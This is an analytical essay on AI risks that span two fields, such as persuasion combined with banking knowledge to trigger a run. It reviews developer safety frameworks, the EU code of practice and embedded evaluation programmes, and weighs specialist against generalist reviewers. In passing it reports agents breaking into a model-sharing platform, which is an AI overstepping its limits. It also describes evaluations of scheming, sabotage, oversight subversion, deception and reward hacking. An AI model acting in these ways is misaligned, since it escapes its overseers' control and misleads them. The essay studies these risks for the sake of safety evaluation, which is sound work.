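# Generalist and specialist reviewers in the search for AI risks that cross domains

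## What a cross-domain risk is and who could notice it

Developers and government institutes test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause severe harm. They mostly divide these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, by field: people who know biology look at biological weapons, people who know computer security look at hacking, and others look at manipulation or at a model's capacity to act on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the abilities that need testing in much the same way, and adds that unexpected ones are often discovered only after developers have built and deployed a system. Some harms need abilities from two fields at once. Testers who divide the work by field might not notice these harms, and it is unclear what kind of reviewer would do better.

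A language model might be able to write convincing rumours and also identify a bank that is short of cash. A persuasion expert would find that it can write false news that some readers believe, which is unwelcome but common. A banking expert would find that it reads balance sheets well, which a financial analyst would want. But someone could use both abilities to aim a rumour at a bank weak enough for the rumour to bring it down.

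The pairing is worse than its parts because of how bank runs work. Large deposits often exceed the limit of government insurance, so their owners have reason to leave early if they expect others to leave. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, describe the danger with a ratio from earlier work by Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru:

coverage = (assets − s × uninsured deposits − insured deposits) ÷ insured deposits

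Here s is the share of uninsured deposits that depositors withdraw in a run. When the value is below zero, the bank can no longer pay its insured depositors. Suppose, with invented figures, that two banks each hold £60 million in insured deposits and £40 million in uninsured deposits. The first has assets worth £110 million and survives even if every uninsured depositor leaves. The second has assets worth only £80 million and fails once more than half of the uninsured money is withdrawn. A rumour that led to the withdrawal of 60% of uninsured deposits would strain the first bank and cause the second to fail. Persuasion raises s, and someone with financial knowledge can identify a bank that would fail at that level of withdrawals.

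One study offers thin evidence that AI-generated rumours could cause a bank run. The research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed such rumours to UK bank customers, in a study covered by Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). A third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27% "somewhat likely". The study also estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1 million in deposits. But people who say in a survey that they would move their money may well not do it, and the study calculated the £1 million from average deposits, advertising prices and guesses about audience size, without accounting for how weak the bank is. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the scenario as a hazard because no such run had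 happened.

Evidence on the combination itself comes from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Cookson and colleagues found that banks with high earlier exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. Exposure combined with the classical balance-sheet weaknesses predicted worse runs and larger deposit outflows. In the 2023 draft, they had reported that the effect of uninsured deposits alone became small and statistically insignificant once they allowed for its interaction with Twitter conversation. The tweets were not an AI campaign, so the result applies to one only to the extent that the same mechanism operates. In the revised paper, attention amplified the run risks, especially through widely retweeted posts, but negative sentiment did not,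 so a persuasion expert who scores how alarming a model's prose is could be measuring the wrong thing.

### Putting a number on the combination

A cross-domain risk, then, is a risk that depends on capabilities or conditions from two or more fields and is larger than the sum of what each contributes alone. For two capabilities a and b, the excess is

I = R(a,b) − R(a,0) − R(0,b) + R(0,0)

where R is the chance of harm over some fixed period and a zero marks an absent capability. The last term is there because subtracting the two single-capability risks removes the baseline twice. When I is positive, the pair is more dangerous than its parts predict.

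The table gives invented yearly chances of a rumour-driven bank failure.

| | No financial knowledge | Financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **No persuasive skill** | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| **Persuasive skill** | 0.3% | 2% |

The persuasion expert reports an increase of 0.2 percentage points over the baseline, and the banking expert an increase of 0.1. Adding both to the baseline gives a risk of 0.4%. The actual risk is 2%, so I is 1.6 points, and neither expert's report includes that four fifths of the risk.

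The error also affects decisions about safeguards. Judged alone, a filter that stops the model from writing rumours seems to reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.1%. In a model that also has the financial knowledge, the same filter reduces the risk by 1.8 points, from 2% to 0.2%, which is nine times as much. A developer who relies on the persuasion report alone may decide that the filter is not worth adding.

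Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) apply it to lung cancer data in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone and 4.5% with both. The interaction is 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk for people with both exposures.

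Their tutorial also contains a warning. Whether two factors interact depends on the scale. If one compares ratios instead of differences, smoking and asbestos together do slightly less than expected, because multiplying their separate effects predicts a risk above 4.5%. Indeed, if both factors have any effect at all, an interaction must exist on at least one of the two scales, so the bare statement that two capabilities "interact" conveys very little. VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales but regard differences as the more relevant measure for public health, since differences count the people an intervention would save. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. (The invented bank figures pass either way: multiplying the separate effects predicts 0.6%, still far below 2%.)

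In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that expected losses add up whether or not the domains depend on one another, but point out that the loss in each domain has to come from the world in which all the other disturbances are also present. The persuasion expert's 0.3% is the wrong number to add because it comes from a world without the financial knowledge.

The zero in R(a,0) stands for a test in which the model never uses its knowledge of banking, since nobody can switch that knowledge off. The blind spot therefore comes from the scope of the test, and a specialist could avoid it with a wide enough test. For example, a persuasion expert who let the model pick its own target might come close to measuring the full 2% without knowing much about banks.

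No one has yearly probabilities this precise for rare AI disasters either. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes coarse bands instead, such as orders of magnitude. These are often good enough. For example, if one band runs from 0.1% to 1% and the next from 1% to 10%, 0.4% and 2% fall in different bands.

### Chains, amplification and cascades

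Capabilities can combine in several ways, and each leaves different traces for a reviewer to find.

In a chain, one capability supplies a step that another needs. Safety engineers draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the failures that must occur together to produce it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) name a 1975 study of nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of the method. They also note that some simpler models of cyber risk treat the factors as independent or only weakly related, and so miss how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones. Chains produce a large interaction without any exotic mechanism. Suppose a plot has two steps, and each succeeds 10% of the time without AI help and 50% of the time with it. The unaided plot works 1% of the time. Help with either step raises that to 5%, and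 help with both raises it to 25%, where adding the separate increases predicts 9%. If neither step is possible without help, experts who each consider help with only one step will report no added risk.

Amplification occurs when one capability increases the harm from another. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of false information during an emergency, when people who no longer trust official messages respond badly to a power failure or a pandemic that they might otherwise have got through. The chance of the power failure may not change, so R has to stand for expected loss here instead of the chance of harm. With invented figures, a cyberattack on a hospital might cost £10 million, a campaign of health rumours £2 million, and both in the same week £30 million, because patients ignore the hospital's instructions. A cyber expert would have predicted the attack correctly but underestimated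 its cost.

In a cascade, one harm sets off another. For example, an infrastructure failure cuts communications, the loss of communications hampers coordination, and economic losses then slow the repair. The run on Silicon Valley Bank somewhat resembled a cascade, since other American regional banks came under severe strain after it. Harm can spread to a second field because of conditions in the world, even if the model has only one dangerous ability, so a test of the model alone can miss a cascade completely. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish cascades from failures with a shared cause, such as when several services go down together because they depend on the same faulty software. The two kinds of failure look alike from outside but need different remedies. A barrier between two services stops a cascade, but it doesn't fix a fault that both already contain.

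The two capabilities could also be in different models, with one model picking the bank and another writing the rumour. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to evaluate interactions between models as well as between capabilities, and warns that tests of single models can understate the risk when several work together.

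It is hard to say how common cross-domain risks are. Wisakanto and colleagues write that risks "often" arise from unexpected interactions between capabilities, and they criticise developers' safety policies for overlooking them, but "often" is their judgement, not the result of a count. Catalogues of AI risks might provide a count, but they are built for another purpose. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 categories of AI risk. The underlying catalogue assigns each documented risk only to its most relevant category, although the categories overlap. The study gives the example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

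### Reviewers and the work of review

Fault trees and similar methods can analyze a combination of events once someone has identified it. As Jackson and colleagues observe, the classical methods assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which suits a reactor much better than a general-purpose AI. So whether a dangerous combination is found depends a good deal on who looks for it.

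A specialist reviewer has deep knowledge of one field and judges a system mainly within that field. In siloed review, specialists from each field test and report separately, and nobody is responsible for risks that combine fields. A generalist reviewer has working knowledge of several fields but isn't an expert in any field the review covers. In the bank case, this might be a policy analyst who has read about both deposit insurance and propaganda. A double specialist is an expert in both fields, such as a bank supervisor who has also done research on disinformation. A mixed team consists of specialists from different fields who are expected to produce a joint assessment.

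These people have four jobs. The first is to think of the risk. The second is to test for it, which in the bank case means checking, without starting a real run, whether the model can pick out weak banks from public accounts and whether its rumours would lead depositors to withdraw their money. The third is to judge the size of the risk, since 0.4% and 2% are very different answers. The fourth is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, warn the banks or accept the danger. Wisakanto and colleagues arrange their method in a similar order, from finding hazards through evidence and estimates to a report card for the people who decide.

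An arrangement may be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. The policy analyst might connect rumours with weak banks but overrate the danger, not knowing how quickly a central bank can lend to a bank in trouble. A bank supervisor who knows nothing of propaganda would judge the size of the problem well, but quite possibly nobody would ask. Few people are expert in even one of the 276 pairs that 24 categories of risk make, so double specialists are hard to find, even though they seem ideal. A mixed team has all the knowledge it needs, provided that its members tell each other what they know. The decision is different because it depends on how much risk a society will bear as well as on facts. For that job, Raman and colleagues want people whose expertise lies outside AI, and even outside the risk area itself.

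There are three main views on who should search for cross-domain risks. Those who favour specialists argue that a dangerous combination almost always includes a step that is hard and dangerous in its own field, where thorough experts will catch it. Those who favour generalists argue that nobody can see the combination from within one field, so someone who knows several must look for it. Supporters of mixed teams reply that people with broad knowledge can suggest a risk, but experts from the fields concerned must work together to test it and estimate its size. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements by having each review the same AI system for the same hidden combinations, so most of the evidence has to come from scientific peer review, intelligence analysis and forecasting.

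## How AI evaluations are divided by domain today

All three views concern an arrangement that AI developers largely chose themselves. A developer's frontier safety framework is a published policy that names the severe risks the developer tracks, how it tests for them and which results trigger action. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability in one domain at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control in separate sections, much as developers do.

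### The risks that developers track

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which the company still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to develop a new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Another threshold concerns misaligned models in positions where they could commit sabotage, and the last concerns models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

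None of the four thresholds joins two fields such as biology and persuasion. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack or manipulation, and for concerns it leaves out, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But the sabotage threshold does combine three conditions: people must rely heavily on the model, it must have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it must have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. One of Anthropic's reasons for the research threshold is that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

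Ease of testing also affects what a developer tests for. Anthropic names AI, energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security. For now it tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. A model that sped up robotics and weapons development together could cross the threshold as Anthropic words it, but the current tests do not cover those fields.

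OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each, but sets none for its research categories, which include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked.

Raman and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who recommended testing for interactions, found that OpenAI's earlier framework acknowledged interacting capabilities but left them out of its thresholds. The 2025 revision only partly changed this. Some of its levels combine knowledge of a field with the ability to act alone, but every level still belongs to one category, and none requires, for example, both biological and cyber skill. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra was the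 first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with the same security knowledge that needed help at every step would not meet that description.

Making a safeguard depend on two abilities together can also weaken it, as a dispute over an earlier model shows. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for a model with High cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant the requirement to apply when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. On that reading, the requirement doesn't apply to a model with only one of the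 two. Long-range autonomy is also one of the abilities for which OpenAI has set no level, so outsiders can't easily check when the condition is met.

OpenAI may change the categories again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models and Astra came close to the Critical cyber level. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. In a separate document published in May on how its practices fit California law and European rules, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

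It is less clear who at OpenAI looks across the categories. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI has lost an obvious place for someone to connect a biologist's finding with a security expert's.

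Of the three companies, Google DeepMind tracks the widest range of risks. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company also takes what it calls an exploratory approach to misalignment, looking for a model with enough awareness of its situation and enough stealth to undermine human control, which is again a joint condition. Like the other two, it has no level that combines two subject fields.

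The table compares the three frameworks with the European code of practice.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Automated AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Two thresholds | None | None | One threshold | One threshold, for sabotage |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Two levels | Two levels | None | Two levels | Research categories only |
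| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory |
| **EU Code of Practice, July 2025** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Listed as a source of risk | Yes |

Developers do write some combinations into their thresholds, but these all involve a model acting on its own or escaping control. The rumour-driven bank run involves neither. Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold for the persuasion involved, and none of the frameworks tracks knowledge of banking. Google DeepMind comes closest to covering the case, because its manipulation level refers to high-stakes settings without restricting them to a field. A tester there who thought of banks could choose frightened depositors as the setting.

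### Looking beyond the list

A developer can also look for combinations outside its thresholds, and Anthropic has committed to an assessment that could include them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must assess each threat separately and then the overall risk. The policy does not specify how to get from the separate assessments to the overall one. Simply adding up the separate risks would repeat the mistake in the bank example.

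Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens with misalignment in high-stakes settings. One claim in its argument there is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modelling means setting out the specific ways in which a model could cause harm. Stating the claim explicitly is useful because a reviewer who found a dangerous route that Anthropic had not considered could challenge it directly. But the claim is part of the section on misalignment, so it doesn't cover people using a model to combine, for example, chemistry and persuasion.

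Open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of risks, is the more direct way to find behaviour that nobody has listed. OpenAI uses the term more narrowly, for work in which outside teams apply their own methods to reach a claim or assessment about "a particular frontier capability". For GPT-5, the company arranged outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight, the feasibility of laboratory plans, and offensive cybersecurity. A team with such a brief has less freedom to choose its subject than its methods. A biologist who noticed that the model was also good at deceiving suppliers would have to decide whether the discovery fell within the job.

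After finding an odd behaviour, someone has to work out how it could lead to harm and then add that route to the risks under study. Stelling, Murray and colleagues included this step in the 65 criteria they used to rate twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and almost all failed to identify unknown risks systematically. The rating measures what companies wrote down, so a company that searches widely for unknown risks but doesn't describe the practice would score badly. Even so, a written procedure matters when a finding crosses two fields. Unless the procedure assigns someone to follow up, the biologist and the cyber team may each assume that the other will.

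### The European code of practice

European rules go somewhat further. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. The code's chapter on safety and security specifies four risks that signatories must always assess:

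- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. To help them identify these risks, Appendix 1 lists essential characteristics, such as a significant impact on the European market, and contributing ones, such as being "compounding or cascading". A contributing characteristic strengthens the case for treating a risk as systemic but isn't enough on its own. The phrase "compounding or cascading" also fits cascades and amplification better than chains, in which one ability supplies a step that another needs.

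Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. OpenAI already does this kind of testing, and the measure makes it an obligation. But the testing is meant to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", so it too starts from a risk that someone has already named. A manipulation tester who lets the model pick its own target may still come across the bank risk, depending on how curious the tester is and how much time the developer allows.

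The code also requires signatories to decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, somebody ought to consider the risks together at this point, but the code doesn't provide a method for doing so.

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the domain, so that their understanding is "multi-disciplinary". The qualifications it suggests, such as a doctorate or three years of applied work in a relevant field, all relate to the particular risk being evaluated. A developer could therefore comply by forming four teams, each with AI engineers and experts in one subject. The biology team would include a virologist, and the manipulation team would include a psychologist. Every team would be multi-disciplinary, but the review would still be siloed because the virologist and the psychologist would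 never have to meet.

### The people who do the testing

Many testers may have no subject expert to work with. In a 2026 interview study of 22 practitioners, none reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. If this is typical, much red teaming lacks even the siloed experts that the frameworks imply.

The interviews covered only 22 practitioners, however, so work with outside experts could be uncommon rather than absent. If one practitioner in ten worked with outside experts, a random sample of 22 would still include none of them about 10% of the time, and interview studies seldom draw random samples. The largest developers clearly bring in subject experts for the most severe risks. OpenAI's outside assessment of laboratory plans needed people who understand laboratories, and Anthropic's evaluators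 include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The interviews are probably a better guide to everyday red teaming than to the tests used to make decisions about catastrophic risk.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red teamers for *Organization Matters*, a study of the organisations around testers. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unseen until after release, partly because of resistance and inertia inside companies. They recommend user research and red teaming throughout development instead of a single round of tests. The study is about harm to users, so it gives no direct evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. But it suggests that adding a reviewer with the right knowledge, whether a generalist or a specialist, may achieve little if the company is slow to act on what that person reports.

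### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 both companies began to place outside evaluators inside their organisations. The published scopes of this work mostly keep to one area, the behaviour of the models themselves. The arrangement could have loosened the division by domain, because evaluators who can talk to staff and see models in training aren't confined to the tests that a developer hands over.

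Anthropic's first agreement, in September, was with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives Accenture the fairly broad job of evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments in many industries use AI, and Anthropic wants Accenture's evaluators to draw on that experience. They would be better placed than most to notice a danger that depends on how a bank or a hospital works. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to identify blind spots, although it acknowledged that many details of the arrangement were still unsettled.

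A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, but Anthropic can require some redactions.

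*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, covers a single domain, how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, but security experts and biologists outside the company cannot examine it to work out what faster AI research means for their own fields.

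*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors that have signed agreements with the company. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication.

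Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. This work crosses boundaries within the company, since different groups often handle training, testing and internal use, but it covers only one kind of risk.

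Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project. For six weeks from early December, staff of this nonprofit research lab will check how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. Because Transluce will review OpenAI's tests as well as the models, it could in principle point out that a test is too narrow. But it will see only selected alignment evaluations, and its assignment does not include comparing them with OpenAI's tests for biological or cyber risk.

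Critics of the OpenAI programme have focused on access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls the four partners credible and their investigations valuable, but also concludes that the access is much more restrictive than promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

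Restricted access matters especially when looking for combinations of capabilities, because a reviewer who finds one capability needs permission to test for the other. Suppose Transluce found that a model was unusually good at manipulating people and wanted to know whether it could also choose financial targets. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has committed to reporting what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

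Anthropic's rules for reviewing its Risk Reports allow a similar division. When a model crosses the research threshold and the public report omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine the report. The July version of the policy clarifies that Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as someone sees every section. METR had already reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on automated research, using a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also wants outside reviewers to comment on the overall level of risk, but a reviewer with only one section would find that difficult. The only people certain to have the whole report are within Anthropic's own structure. They are the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, who both approve the report, the board and trustees,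 and at least 200 employees.

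## The case for specialist reviewers

A review divided by field could still stop most dangerous combinations. If a plot needs one rare ability, and experts recognise that ability and the developer restricts it, the plot fails even if nobody thought of the combination. This argument applies much better to weapons that could kill many people than to the rumour-driven bank run, since neither writing rumours nor reading balance sheets is a rare ability. Most of the evidence for it comes from biology.

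### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Much of what experts know is not in textbooks. A virologist may see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to list the signs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argue in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that policy debates about bioterrorism tend to leave it out and focus on access to materials and genetic data, which makes speculative scenarios seem already close. Scientists at a workshop the three held drew a comparison with aircraft. Engineers build them from standard parts, but that does not enable a member of the public to build one and fly it. A reviewer who knew about the parts but not the skill needed to use them would overrate the danger.

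The Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025, was an attempt to test such knowledge. Researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it, and virologists with doctorates wrote and checked its 322 questions. The questions are about solving laboratory problems, and the virologists chose ones that a web search would not easily answer. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, expert virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. On questions matched to each expert's specialty, o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

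The experts know a lot more than their 22% score suggests. In the current version, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking every correct statement and no wrong one. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶).

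Models have kept improving. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, compares 13 downloadable models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. The best model scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. By the same rough arithmetic, these scores correspond to judging 91% and 77% of statements correctly, which is a large gap but smaller than the one between the scores.

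Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, so these models' test scores don't by themselves show that specialists have lost their advantage. METR (2026) pointed out that it was unclear whether a novice could turn the models' knowledge into practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025, chosen partly for their scores on biology tests, including the virology one. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

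So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results look quite different for biology tasks that need only a computer and no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on such tasks.

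Specialists also helped explain why the laboratory novices had failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only barrier. Only someone who knew the right advice could have noticed the errors. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, which makes the 2025 trial less reassuring than it first appeared. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route requires only foundational skills.

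There is still a gap between models' test scores and their usefulness in practice, though. Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a difficult virology task, with help from either an early version of its model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. Both models score above 50% on the virology test, but an expert gave 17 of the 20 plans zero. The study was small and assessed only written plans, but a reviewer without laboratory knowledge probably couldn't have predicted the result from the test scores. Models are also still weaker where judgement matters. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that they did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse at tasks that call for tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would try first. In November OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI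 agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests may miss how ambiguous everyday results are because they use images selected for scientific papers.

All this supports giving specialists a large part in the review, but it doesn't show that they should work alone. Jefferson and colleagues describe a collective kind of tacit knowledge that develops only when experts from different disciplines work together, so a virologist working alone would lack it too. Experts in the same field may also disagree, and a developer that asks only one biologist may get an answer that another would reject. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found wide differences among experts on how much AI adds to biological threats.

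### The cost of false alarms

Specialists are also valuable for the alarms they prevent. In 2025 researchers announced that an AI model trained on genetic sequences had designed new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the work appeared in *Science* the following year. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, disputes that they were new in any important sense. The post compares the model to one that has read 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then produces something very like it when given the opening line. A generalist who took the announcement at face value might have built several alarming scenarios on it. (The same blogger nevertheless wants this kind of research to stop, so an expert who doubts a claim about the present may still worry about the future.)

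Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict evaluation can hold back useful models and erode people's trust in it, which will matter when a real danger appears. A generalist who looks for combinations is especially likely to raise such false alarms because there are so many combinations and most are harmless.

In an invented example, reviewers receive 1,000 proposed combinations, of which 10 are dangerous. A generalist flags nine of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, which makes 99 false alarms. A specialist flags six of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes about 10 false alarms. The generalist finds three more dangers but raises about 89 more false alarms, or roughly 30 for each extra danger.

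Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should design studies mainly to avoid misses. If a false alarm takes up a few days of an expert's time, preventing a pandemic easily justifies 30 of them. If each one delays a medical model by several months, the answer is less obvious. Detection rates measured outside AI give some idea of how realistic the invented percentages are.

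### Finding the hardest step

The best argument for specialists is about bottlenecks. Suppose a plot needs three independent steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The whole plot succeeds 0.25% of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025

A model that raises the chance of success at both easy steps from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the total only to 0.81%, and even perfect help with both could not bring it above 1%. A model that raises the hard step from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the total to 12.5%. Improving one step multiplies the total by that step's new chance divided by its old one, so improving an easy step can at most double the risk, while improving the hard step can multiply it by up to 100.

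A specialist who watches the hard step doesn't need to know about the other two. A model that helped with all three would raise the total to 40.5%, and the specialist would underestimate that risk. But 12.5% is already reason enough to restrict the model, and the restriction would also reduce the combined risk.

Identifying the hard step in an attack takes knowledge of the field, since that step can differ between attackers. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an outsider attacking critical infrastructure has to learn about the target first, but a disgruntled employee already knows it, so a model that is good at gathering such information helps the employee little. The ability to reach other machines on the network without setting off an alarm matters more for the employee. A reviewer who scored the model's "hacking ability" as one number would miss this difference.

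Google DeepMind has tried to find bottlenecks systematically. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven typical kinds of attack. They used records of past breaches and expert estimates to judge which phases require the most resources from attackers. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, on 50 challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones.

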